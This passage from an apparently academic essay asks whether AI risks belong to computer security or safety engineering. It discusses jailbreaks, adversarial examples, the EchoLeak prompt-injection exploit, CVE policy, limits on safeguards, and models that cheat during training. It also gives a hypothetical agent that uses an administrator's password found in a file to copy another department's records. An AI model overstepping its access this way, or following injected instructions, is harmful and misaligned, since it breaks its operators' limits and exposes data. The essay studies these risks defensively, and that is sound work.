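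### Three hard cases

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users provoked it into posting offensive messages. Many people who goad a chatbot are bored or curious and don't intend to hurt anyone. Intent is a poor guide here because the developer sees only what users type, and a bored teenager and a professional propagandist can type the same sentence. Qi and colleagues accept that such users are in a grey area between accident and attack, but for the developer's purposes they are much closer to attackers, because they choose inputs that the chatbot responds badly to and share the ones that work. As a result, the chatbot's average failure rate in ordinary conversations no longer predicts how often it will fail.

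A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore the restrictions its developer trained into it. Critics of jailbreak research often point out that a jailbroken model's instructions for building a bomb may be too naive to be useful. Under Lin and colleagues' test, a jailbreak is still a security matter because someone deliberately attacked the system. Qi and colleagues agree. They argue that jailbreaks matter because the developer meant to guarantee the restriction, and studying how it breaks while the results are harmless prepares developers for models whose answers would be dangerous.

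That is a good argument for the research, but it does not make the harmless jailbreak itself a large risk, because the jailbreak would do almost no harm. Similarly, the OpenSSL flaw posed little risk to a company that never handled the affected messages. Counting successful jailbreaks measures how strong a safeguard is, but a developer needs other evidence to estimate how much harm would follow.

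The hardest case is an AI agent that breaks into a computer when nobody wanted it to. Suppose a company tells an agent to finish a sales report by morning. The database rejects the agent's password, so the agent finds an administrator's password in an old file, signs in and copies another department's records. Since October 2026, US agencies have used the term "control incident" for a significant action that an agent takes without being told to and that breaks its operator's limits.

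This is a safety failure for the agent's developer under Lin and colleagues' definition, because nobody intended the harm. It is also an ordinary breach of confidentiality for the database's owner, whose access log may look the same as it would after a human intrusion. The standard vocabulary fits this case badly, because NIST's guide to risk assessment defines an adversary as an individual, group, organisation or government, and an attack as a kind of malicious activity, so the break-in would not count as an attack.

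The comparison by Qi and colleagues also gives a mixed result, but a more useful one. The agent has no malicious human behind it, which puts it on the safety side, but it looks for another way in when the first one fails. NIST calls this threat shifting when human adversaries do it, and warns that it often leads them to the least protected route. The owner of the database should therefore plan for the worst route available, as they would against a burglar. The choice of defence depends more on whether something is searching for a way through than on whether anyone meant harm, though intent matters for deciding whom to blame or prosecute.

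### Does security presuppose an attacker?

Those who want a separate discipline for AI risk often reason along these lines:

1. Security's methods presuppose an attacker.
2. AI systems also cause harm when there is no attacker.
3. Security's methods are therefore not enough to manage the risks of AI.

The experiments on extrapolation establish the second premise. The first is wrong, at least as a description of what security specialists are supposed to do. NIST's guide sorts the sources of threats into four types. Adversarial sources are people and organisations that attack. Accidental sources are users and administrators who make mistakes in their everyday work. Structural sources are failures of equipment, software or controls such as air conditioning, and environmental sources include fires, floods and power cuts. In one of NIST's examples, a server could go offline because of a flood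 of hostile traffic, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a loss of power.

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University takes a similar view to NIST. It divided cyber security risks into 13 subclasses, only one of which covers people's deliberate actions (SEI, 2010). Others cover mistakes, failures to act, faulty hardware, badly designed procedures and trouble with suppliers.

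Still, the premise has some basis, because security specialists have given more thought to attackers than to accidents, though they plan for both. The glossary in NIST's guide uses another federal body's definition of cyber security, which is the ability to defend the use of cyberspace from cyber attacks. The guide also provides separate scales for an adversary's capability, intent and choice of targets, but only one scale, the range of effects, for all other threat sources together.

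A trained model's failures might fit NIST's existing category of structural failures, which includes those that occur when circumstances go beyond the expected operating parameters. The network for diagnosing skin lesions, which had learned to rely on doctors' ink markings, could fail in roughly this way at a clinic where the markings no longer correlated with cancer. But the category depends on somebody having worked out what the expected parameters are. Engineers can look up the temperature at which a disk drive becomes unreliable, but nobody has a comparable list of the conversations in which a chatbot will behave well.

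A limit of security that is harder to overcome is that an AI system can cause harm without any security failure. NIST defines information security risks as those that arise from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Suppose a nurse with a valid account asks a hospital's chatbot for a drug dose and it confidently gives the wrong one. The patient is in danger even though no secret has leaked, nobody has altered the model without permission, and the service is running.

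Calling the chatbot's wrong answer a loss of integrity would stretch the term. Qi and colleagues use a standard definition, under which a system has integrity if it performs its intended function unimpaired and free from unauthorised manipulation. The wrong answer arguably counts as an impairment, even though nobody manipulated the chatbot. But if every wrong answer is a loss of integrity, security covers all of engineering, and an organisation that relied on its security staff for all of it would need them to judge matters outside their expertise, such as drug doses.

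The argument works better without a claim about attackers. Security's methods protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, but AI systems can cause harm while all three are intact, so those methods need supplementing. This doesn't establish that AI requires a new discipline, because engineers in other fields have spent decades preventing harm from systems that nobody attacked.

### Software "with a little bit extra"

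Victoria Pillitteri, who supervises computer scientists at NIST, told a workshop in January 2026 that AI systems are in many ways "just smart software, fancy software with a little bit extra", according to OODA Loop's *NIST's AI guidance pushes cybersecurity boundaries*. She concluded that security specialists can adapt what they already know and should not start from scratch.

Pillitteri's reasons are practical. A model runs on servers that need updates and behind accounts that need passwords, and the file that holds its weights needs protection from theft like any other valuable file. In NIST's *Cybersecurity and AI* (2025), she wrote that many of the controls for AI are the same as those for other software and that repeating them would serve no purpose. She proposed concentrating on the controls that AI changes. Her slides for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) explain how an organisation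 can do this. It starts with the controls it should already have for systems of moderate importance, assesses the risks of its particular use of AI, and then adapts or adds controls to fill the gaps. Security staff, many of whom had told NIST they were already overstretched, would not have to learn a second framework.

The usual computer security practice of reporting and fixing vulnerabilities has worked for some AI products. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, found and reported vulnerabilities in the products of three leading US AI companies. To judge how difficult the attacks would be, it built complete working exploits, including one that could compromise ChatGPT's agent mode. The companies fixed every issue.

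Pillitteri's claim is narrower than the slogan suggests. She was talking about controls for cybersecurity and privacy, and someone could agree with her and still worry about the nurse's chatbot. The OODA Loop brief presents her remark as a summary of a long-standing view that newer NIST guidance was starting to move away from. At the same workshop, CAISI's presentation described some risks of AI agents as the same as those of older software, and others as new, arising when a model's output is combined with tools that can act on it. A session on securing AI also listed difficulties that don't require an attacker, including AI's unpredictable responses, who is accountable for its decisions, and how much it should be allowed to decide alone.

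### The claim of system safety

If computer security leaves out harm without an attacker, safety engineers are well placed to address it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued for decades that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators and surroundings, and that a system can be dangerous even if every part works as designed. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that the software had probably mistaken a brief signal from the unfolding landing legs for touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still well above the ground. The sensors and the software had each worked as specified, but their designers had not foreseen how they would interact.

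The resulting method starts with the losses people want to prevent and works backwards to the conditions that would allow them. In the hospital example, the loss is a patient receiving the wrong dose. The remedy might be a pharmacist's check or a rule that the chatbot can quote doses only from an approved table, and neither requires repairing the model. Leveson and William Young argued in 2014 that the same analysis can serve security, because the losses to be prevented are the same whether or not somebody causes them on purpose. NIST's server example fits this argument, since a power cut makes the server just as unavailable as an attack does.

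Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, has applied this tradition to AI. Qi and colleagues cite her as an advocate of keeping alignment, system safety and security distinct. In 2023 she proposed that assessors borrow the operational design domain from self-driving cars. This is a description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work, and without one, a claim that a model is safe has no clear meaning. Once the conditions are described, an assessor can look for hazards within them and forbid use outside them.

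This approach is difficult to apply to general-purpose models. The lander had one mission, and its engineers could in principle have listed every signal its legs might send. People use the same chatbot for legal questions, homework and car repairs, and its developer earns money by leaving those uses unrestricted. This variety could be a reason to approve uses one at a time, as regulators do with drugs. That seems right for a hospital, but it helps the developer less, because the developer has to decide whether to release the model before knowing how hospitals and everyone else will use it.

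Some in the safety tradition also object that others have taken over their vocabulary. An opinion piece published by the research programme AlgoSoc (2023) said that the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park looked increasingly like "safety washing". This matters in practice because a company can satisfy the public with talk of safety while doing none of the hazard analysis that an aircraft maker would have to do.

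### Whether a model can be safe by itself

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a model is neither safe nor unsafe in itself. They compared trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad purposes.

Their best argument is that the model can lack the information it needs to tell whether a request is harmful. Suppose someone asks for a polite email reminding a customer to open an attached invoice. An accounts clerk might send this request, and so might a criminal whose attachment contains malicious software. Both requests have the same text, and the model never sees the attachment, so it must either refuse many honest clerks or help some criminals. Training can't fix this, because the request doesn't contain the fact that makes the email harmful. The recipient's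 email system can scan the attachment, so it is better placed to stop the attack.

A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), accepts much of this but finds the conclusion too broad. Some protective measures make sense in the model, some in the product around it and some in the setting where people use it, and choosing among them takes judgement. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, for instance, would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands, so the model is a sensible place to block them.

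Emergent misalignment is also evidence against the stronger claim. When fine-tuning on bad car advice leads a model to suggest robbery, the fault is in the weights and is present in any product that uses them. The harm still depends on the setting, since a suggestion in a chat window does less damage than the same tendency in an agent with access to a bank account. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore more convincing about misuse, where the missing information is about the user, than about faults that training has put into the model.

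### Attackers as an early warning

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend), argued in 2016 that alignment failures will often appear first as security problems. If a model behaves badly in some unusual situation, ordinary users might not run into it for years, but people who profit from the bad behaviour have a reason to find that situation and create it on purpose. On this view, a developer who works on resisting attacks today also gains practice with faults that could later cause harm without an attacker, so alignment and security researchers have good reason to work together.

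This is often true, but not always. Doctors' ink misled the skin lesion network with no attacker involved. Attackers are also unlikely to expose a fault that appears only in circumstances they can't produce, such as when a company has put a model in charge of other agents.

Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, objected in 2023 to treating alignment as a branch of security. He disputed the advice that alignment researchers should assume, as security specialists do, that anything that can go wrong will. He argued that security is hard largely because intelligent opponents look for flaws, whereas a model in training is not an opponent unless something has already gone wrong. He also pointed out that trained networks often tolerate crude alterations that would ruin a secured program. A network usually still works after small changes to many of its weights, while a single wrong character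 can break an encryption routine.

Pope makes a good objection to applying security's pessimism to every question about training. The objection has less force once a model is public, because millions of people can then send it anything they like and some of them want it to fail. Christiano's claim requires only these human attackers, who certainly exist, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. They differ over agents. If agents search for ways around their limits, defenders have to assume an intelligent opponent, even though they built it themselves, but if this is rare, they can still reasonably rely on ordinary accident statistics.

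### The UK institute's change of name

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the government's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) explained that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would gain a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and it would also cooperate with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory.

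Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* (2025) called the move a significant departure from the original mandate. Both accounts are partly true. The government's 2023 plans had included social harms such as bias, which the new description excluded, but weapons and cyber-attacks had been priorities all along. AI Now, a research institute critical of the AI industry, saw the defence partnership as a turn towards military uses of AI, and warned that the models' own cyber vulnerabilities could threaten national security.

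Lin and colleagues define security as protecting an AI system from attackers. The government used the word in the institute's new name mostly to mean protecting the public from people who use AI, and a criminal who gets useful help from a chatbot may not have attacked it. The announcement did not mean that the institute would work mainly on stolen weights and tampered training data.

Under its new name, the institute still worked on risks that don't involve a human attacker. In a statement to Parliament ten days after the change, Kyle (2025) cited the *International AI Safety Report* to say that risks could come from the models themselves as well as from malicious people, and said that the institute would be critical to dealing with them. The following year, Golechha and colleagues at the institute published their experiments on models that learn to cheat during training and then misbehave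 elsewhere.

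## Vulnerabilities and patches: what counts as a flaw in a model

OpenSSL's buffer overflow was a vulnerability by any definition, and changing a few lines of code fixed it. A chatbot that explains how to build a bomb if someone words the request cleverly also has a weakness that people can use to cause harm. But its developer can't point to the lines responsible, and specialists disagree about whether such a weakness belongs in the catalogues security teams use. Research on image classifiers in the 2010s helps explain why.

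### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation that needs only simple arithmetic. Take a classifier that works like the junk-mail filter, multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results to get a score. It has 1,000 inputs, and each weight has a size of 0.1, though some are positive and some negative. Now shift every input by 0.01, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each shift adds only 0.001 to the score, but they all push the same way:

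change in score = shift × average weight size × number of inputs = 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1

If the classifier labels an image a cat whenever the score is above zero, it now labels an image that had scored −0.8 a cat, although no input has changed by more than 0.01. The effect grows with the number of inputs, and a photograph can have millions.

Random shifts of the same size have much less effect. If a coin toss decides the direction of each shift, most cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.03. A classifier can therefore cope well with grainy photographs and still fail on an image that looks clean. In tests by Goodfellow and colleagues on handwritten digits, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%, although people could still read the digits. Networks trained on digits with random noise did about as badly, with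 error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%.

The linear account of adversarial examples is now mainly of historical interest. It assumes that a network behaves like a weighted sum near any one input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that networks are unusually non-linear in the directions where adversarial examples lie. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reviews several rival explanations, including one that networks rely on features that predict the right label in the training data but that a small change can disturb.

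The skin lesion network's reliance on surgical ink was a similar fault. It could cause wrong diagnoses at a new clinic without anyone intending harm. Someone who wanted a particular diagnosis, perhaps for an insurance claim, could also try drawing the ink on. In both cases, the network applies what it learned to an input for which its training did not determine the right answer. An attacker searches for such inputs deliberately instead of encountering them by chance, as ordinary users do.

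### Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability partly as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and partly as conditions or behaviour that allow the violation of a security policy. A jailbreak usually causes none of the harms in the first part. When a jailbroken chatbot explains how to build a bomb, the instructions may have come from public sources, nobody has altered the weights, and the service is still running. The jailbreak is then a vulnerability only if the developer's rules about what the chatbot may discuss count as a security policy.

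OpenAI is the numbering authority for vulnerabilities in its own products. Its policy on CVE identifiers (OpenAI, 2025) excludes jailbreaks, false statements by models and other breaches of its content rules, which the company asks people to report through separate channels.

The CVE Program does not settle whether a flaw in a model counts as a vulnerability. It forbids numbering authorities from deciding a case solely because the product uses AI. It also advises them not to count evading a detector as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails. If numbering authorities applied this advice to chatbots, a developer who failed to block a kind of request it had promised to block would get a CVE entry, while one who had promised nothing would not. A buyer comparing the developers' CVE records could then easily choose the worse product.

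NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that hardly any fault in a model should get a CVE identifier. On this view, a model under attack still calculates its output exactly as its weights specify, and the failure is in the surrounding application, which did not control access or detect malicious queries. The paper compares this to a website that passes a visitor's text unchecked to its database, where the website is at fault because the database works as designed.

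This argument would also imply that OpenSSL's library had no flaw, since it followed its instructions exactly when it copied too many bytes. The library was faulty because it failed to meet a requirement, and a developer who trains a model to refuse certain requests has also set a requirement.

NVIDIA has a better case when it questions whether an identifier would help anyone fix a particular model. Many attacks work on models in general, so separate entries for each model would repeat the same warning. The CVE rules also treat flaws as separate if the maker can fix them independently, but nobody can say in advance whether one round of retraining will stop two jailbreaks or only one. When this is unclear, the rules recommend a single identifier. A model might then have one entry for all its jailbreaks, which would be of little use to a security team.

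NVIDIA allows a possible exception for models whose training data someone has poisoned so that a hidden trigger sets off bad behaviour. Such a fault is reproducible and belongs to a specific file of weights, but both reasons apply equally to a fault that nobody planted. Some of the models that Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned misbehaved only when a prompt resembled code, and a company could accidentally produce a similar model by fine-tuning on carelessly written code.

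### EchoLeak and other flaws in AI products

Flaws in products built on models are easier to catalogue. In 2025 Aim Security discovered one in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2025-32711 and better known as EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes it as the first real-world exploit of its type in a working product to be "zero-click", meaning that it required no action from the victim.

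*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an attack that combined an outside email, an AI assistant's access to company files, a route for sending data out, and prompt injection, in which a model follows text it reads as if the user had written it. Only the prompt injection relied on a weakness of the model, and closing the route out would have prevented the leak without any change to the model. In October 2025, a working group similarly reported to the CVE Board that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves (CVE Board, 2025).

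Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 and NVD rated it at 7.5, although both said an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network without an account or any action by the victim. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no known attacks on customers.

Under a policy published in November 2025, OpenAI generally does not reserve CVE identifiers for flaws on its servers. A flaw like the one it fixed that August in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which could have leaked data from a connected Gmail account, would therefore usually get no CVE entry. The CVE Program, however, recommends assigning an identifier to any flaw that could cause significant harm, even if customers don't need to act. Because practices differ this much, the number of CVE entries is a poor guide to which company's AI products have had more flaws.

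### Why retraining is not a patch

A developer who learns of a jailbreak can train the model on examples of it, each followed by a refusal. There is no faulty line of code to change, so the training adjusts weights throughout the model.

The training examples also can't cover every form the request might take. If a sentence has 20 words that each have two synonyms, people can write it in 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) ways. The developer might train on a few thousand of them and has to rely on the model to refuse the others. Fixing a flaw by training therefore depends on the model extrapolating correctly from the examples, and a failure to do so is often what caused the flaw.

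The experiments with handwritten digits show how incomplete such a repair can be. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples, making new ones as the network changed. The retrained network still misclassified 19.6% of the adversarial examples made for the original network. For OpenSSL, the figure should be zero, because a message that overflowed the buffer in the old version can't do so in the repaired one.

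Retraining can also change other behaviour. In an extreme case, known as emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task changed a model's answers on unrelated subjects. More commonly, a model trained heavily to refuse requests about explosives might start refusing to help chemistry students and demolition firms. Developers can test only for the changes they think of.

Some repairs, such as adding a filter or removing a tool, are ordinary software changes that don't alter the model's weights. If the model runs on the developer's servers, every user gets these changes at once. OpenSSL's maintainers couldn't update every user this way because they didn't control the machines that ran their library. A developer who has published a model's weights can't either, because people who downloaded them can keep using the old version.

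### How much defences help

An incomplete repair can still be worth making. Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9% by training a model on them. The error rate on ordinary digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, so the loss of ordinary accuracy that later researchers found is not inevitable. Among current models, GPT-6 Astra's rate of flags for serious misbehaviour roughly halved, which is evidence that developers can reduce failures without eliminating them.

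The value of a lower attack success rate depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. If each altered digit has a 17.9% chance of fooling the retrained network, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 86% in ten attempts and about 45% in three. A service that suspends an account after a few suspicious requests may gain as much protection as from another round of training.

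Filters add a separate layer of protection by checking what goes into a model or comes out of it. If a model gives harmful answers to 10% of attacks and a filter misses 5% of those answers, only 0.5% of attacks succeed, provided the two fail independently. But an attacker may find wording that disguises the request from both, and in the worst case the filter misses every harmful answer. Developers therefore have to test the model and filter together, and also count how many legitimate requests the combination blocks.

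Certified defences give stronger assurance by proving that no change within stated limits can alter the model's answer. For the linear classifier, no set of shifts of 0.01 or less can move the score by more than 1, so an image that scores 1.5 will still be classified as a cat whatever an attacker does within that limit. An image that scores 0.8 has no such guarantee. The calculation is much harder for a deep network, and the proof does not cover larger shifts or other kinds of change, such as rotating the image. A suitable limit is also hard to find for language, where changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

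### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

A catalogue can also list types of attack instead of individual flaws. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST report (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its development or use, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Each type has an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion, the category that includes adversarial examples. These identifiers remain useful even when individual jailbreaks can't be clearly separated from one another.

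In their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues list prompt injection as a possible violation of availability, integrity and privacy, and also under a separate heading for misuse. Jailbreaks fit clearly under misuse, whereas they had no clear place among the three traditional goals of security. But the list leaves out failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy, so it does not cover a hospital chatbot that gives an honest nurse the wrong dose.

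On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition focused on AI agents, with a separate index of attacks on them. The draft is open for comment until 18 December. Ordinary computer security has a comparable list of common types of weakness, called CWE. CIRCL's *CWE 1427* reproduces the CWE entry for software that builds prompts so that the model can't tell a user's text from the developer's instructions.

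### Reporting a flaw

Someone who finds a flaw in a model may have nowhere to report it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reports. Another 44% accepted reports but did not mention AI, and only 17% made clear which AI flaws they would accept. A command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model, but the study leaves open whether flaws in AI differ enough from other software flaws to need their own disclosure policies.

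*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) recommended that flaws in models be reported privately and then disclosed publicly, as is the practice in computer security. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) called for legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and for centres that would pass reports to everyone affected, since the same flaw can occur in several companies' models.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, consulted 49 experts and then built a working form of their own. The existing forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. Most standardized little more than the model's name. But a developer reproducing a fault in Claude, for example, also needs to know the version, the mode and whether the user reached it through Anthropic's website or another company's product.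 The new form has six required fields and can send one report to several developers and registries.

Longpre and colleagues also avoid the argument over the word "vulnerability" by using "flaw", which they define as conditions or behaviour that allow the violation of a policy concerning safety, security or other undesirable effects. This resembles the CVE Program's wording about security policies but is broader, so it covers both a jailbreak and a wrong drug dose. Those who receive the reports still have to decide which are urgent. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a problem nobody expects to eliminate needs a standard severity score. The score would have to change with the model, because the same jailbreak prompt might get useless instructions from a weak model and workable ones from a strong one.

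### Vassilev's theorem

Apostol Vassilev, who co-wrote NIST's taxonomy, has tried to prove that no set of safeguards can be complete. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. The final version appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, and the following month NIST presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

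The proof follows a later version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. It uses a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and has a valid proof.

1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because people can always lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a number n. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. For infinitely many forbidden prompts x, it is therefore true that every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.
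3. Now write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. It stops when the checker accepts a proof that some x has no program of n bits or fewer, and it outputs that x.
4. The search program is short, because the only part that grows with n is the number n itself, which takes about log₂ n bits. If n is a million, that is about 20 bits. If the rest takes 10,000 bits, the whole program has about 10,020, far fewer than a million.
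5. If the search ever stopped, a program shorter than n bits would have output x, and the statement that the checker had just accepted would be false. The search therefore never stops, and the checker never accepts any of these true statements.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow. The statements that the checker can't prove concern the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, and a filter doesn't need to know that length. For example, if a policy forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb", a filter can be right every time by looking for the word, even if nobody can ever prove how short a program for a given prompt could be.

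The definitions widen the gap. Vassilev defines the forbidden prompts as those that the policy deems unacceptable and blocks, so the policy already stops the prompts in the proof. The search program must also be able to identify every forbidden prompt up to any given length, and a method for doing that would already be a perfect filter.

A filter that refuses every prompt is an even simpler counterexample, since nothing can evade it. Such a filter is useless, but the theorem does not require a filter to be useful. A better argument would show that no filter can stop every harmful prompt while letting the harmless ones through. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the invoice email comes close to showing this without any mathematical logic, because the honest clerk and the criminal send the same words.

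Vassilev also gives a version of the theorem for real models, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. In principle, a table of every forbidden prompt would be a perfect filter for such a model, but nobody could build it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of exactly 100 tokens. Vassilev is right that no organisation could test them all, but this is a limit on resources and doesn't depend on Gödel's result.

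NIST recommends that organisations employ testers to look for new jailbreaks before attackers find them, update their safeguards continuously, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This is good advice whether or not the theorem holds. Vassilev describes the goal as making new exploits cost more to find than attackers can afford. If each attempt costs $1 and one in 100 works, a successful prompt costs $100 on average. Reducing the success rate to one in 10,000 raises the average cost to $10,000, which should deter someone who hopes to make $5,000, but not 1,000 people who could split the cost at $10 each and share the prompt.

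The advice also differs less from computer security practice than the announcement suggests. Software makers already have to keep issuing patches. Vassilev contrasts jailbreaks with unknown flaws in traditional software, which have often taken a government's resources to find and exploit, but the surge in CVE entries in 2026 suggests that AI is making software flaws easier to find too.

### What a gatekeeper can guarantee

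*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves a related result with a more careful conclusion. In the paper's setup, an AI agent writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run. One rule is that a program must never perform a certain action. Every decision needs a certificate, which is finite evidence that a machine can check.

The gatekeeper can always confirm a violation by running the program until it performs the forbidden action, but may have no comparable way to confirm that a program is safe. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe if Goldbach's conjecture, which says that no such number exists, is true, but mathematicians had not settled the question when the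 paper appeared. Running the program for a million steps reveals no violation, but doesn't rule out a later one.

The general proof replaces Goldbach's conjecture with the question of whether some other program ever stops. If every safe program had a certificate, the gatekeeper could answer that question for all programs, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible. Some other rules, such as never letting a program's output depend on a secret, are harder still because there is no general way to certify either all the programs that comply or all those that don't.

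This theorem avoids the gap in Vassilev's because the property that the gatekeeper can't always certify is safety itself. Pérez-Acle also accounts for a gatekeeper that refuses everything, which never approves an unsafe program but fails to approve the safe ones. The theorem rules out only a checkable set of rules that approves every safe program and no unsafe ones. A developer can still refuse any program without a certificate of safety. That keeps out every forbidden action but also blocks some useful work, so the theorem gives no reason to think that an attacker must always get through.

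Time limits also help. If programs may run for only an hour, the gatekeeper can check any program by first running it for an hour where it can do no harm. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must spend nearly an hour on some programs. But simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that such programs are rare unless someone writes them deliberately.

The theorem applies equally to programs that people write, so it does not distinguish AI from other software. Pérez-Acle's rules are all precise, but nobody has stated a rule such as "do not help criminals" that precisely. Until someone does, a gatekeeper has no definite property to certify.

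## Instructions and data: why prompt injection resists the classical fix

Database programmers have a precise rule that nothing a visitor types may act as a command, and they can guarantee it with a small change to their code. Prompt injection breaks a similar rule in AI systems, because the model follows text in the material it is reading as if it were an instruction from the user. Nobody has found an equivalent change that guarantees the rule inside a language model.

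### How SQL injection works and how it ends

SQL is the language that programs use to send commands to many databases. Suppose a receptionist at the clinic types a patient's surname into a web page to find a phone number. The page's program puts the name into a ready-made command and sends the whole text to the database:

`SELECT phone FROM patients WHERE surname = 'Jones'`

The quotation marks show where the surname starts and stops. If somebody types `Jones' OR 'a' = 'a` into the box instead, the program sends this:

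`SELECT phone FROM patients WHERE surname = 'Jones' OR 'a' = 'a'`

The quotation mark after Jones now ends the surname early, and the rest becomes part of the command. Since a always equals a, the condition is true for every patient, and the database returns every phone number. The database has worked correctly, but an outsider has written part of its command. An honest receptionist can trigger the same flaw by typing O'Brien, because the apostrophe ends the surname after the O and the leftover letters make the command invalid.

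The remedy is a parameterised query, which has a gap where the surname should go:

`SELECT phone FROM patients WHERE surname = ?`

The program sends the name separately from the command. The database works out the structure of the command before it fills the gap, so it treats whatever goes into the gap as a surname. It now searches for a patient whose surname is the attacker's entire entry, and finds nobody. O'Brien works too, despite the apostrophe. The programmer doesn't have to anticipate what attackers will type. Checking whether the person asking should have Jones's phone number still takes a separate control.

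### One stream of text

Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant to summarise an email in one sentence. The email says that a meeting has moved to Thursday, and ends with "Please answer in French, as Luc will read this too." The assistant might report in English that the meeting has moved and the sender would like a reply in French. Or it might write the summary in French. That would do no harm, but the assistant would have followed an instruction that came from the sender, not the manager.

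The model receives the request and the email as one sequence of tokens and calculates the next token from all of them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, blames the weakness on this joining of trusted and untrusted text. Willison, a programmer, named prompt injection in 2022 because it resembled SQL injection. Developers put markers around the email to label it as data, but the markers are also input, and their effect depends on what the model learned in training. In a database query, by contrast, the database's own code gives the question mark a fixed meaning.

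In June 2026 Willison described experiments by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which models relied more on the style of a text than on its markers. Rewording attacks to look less like a model's own reasoning, without changing their meaning, cut their average success rate from 61% to 10%.

Better markers would not settle every case. If the manager had asked for a draft reply to the email, the assistant should have written it in French. A database can store a surname without interpreting it, but an assistant has to interpret an email to summarise or answer it. *SecPO* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection, excludes cases like the French reply from its definition of the problem by assuming that the agent knows which text to trust and should never follow instructions in the rest.

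### The National Cyber Security Centre's argument

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published a warning against treating the two kinds of injection alike. Its technical director for platforms research, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. SQL injection has a complete remedy because databases handle commands and data differently, and a parameterised query enforces the difference.
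2. A language model handles all its input in the same way, by predicting the next token from the text so far.
3. Filters, special training and markers try to add a distinction that the model lacks. They make injection less likely but can't rule it out.
4. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete remedy.
5. Anyone who deploys a model should assume that an attacker can sometimes control it, limit what it could then do, and decline uses where the remaining risk is too high.

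The first premise is true of databases, but ordinary computers do not distinguish instructions from data at every level. Their memory holds both as the same kind of numbers, which is why the overflow in OpenSSL could let a message run as code. Engineers later added protections, such as marking parts of memory as data that the processor must not run. So even if language models have no built-in distinction, that doesn't show that engineers couldn't add one.

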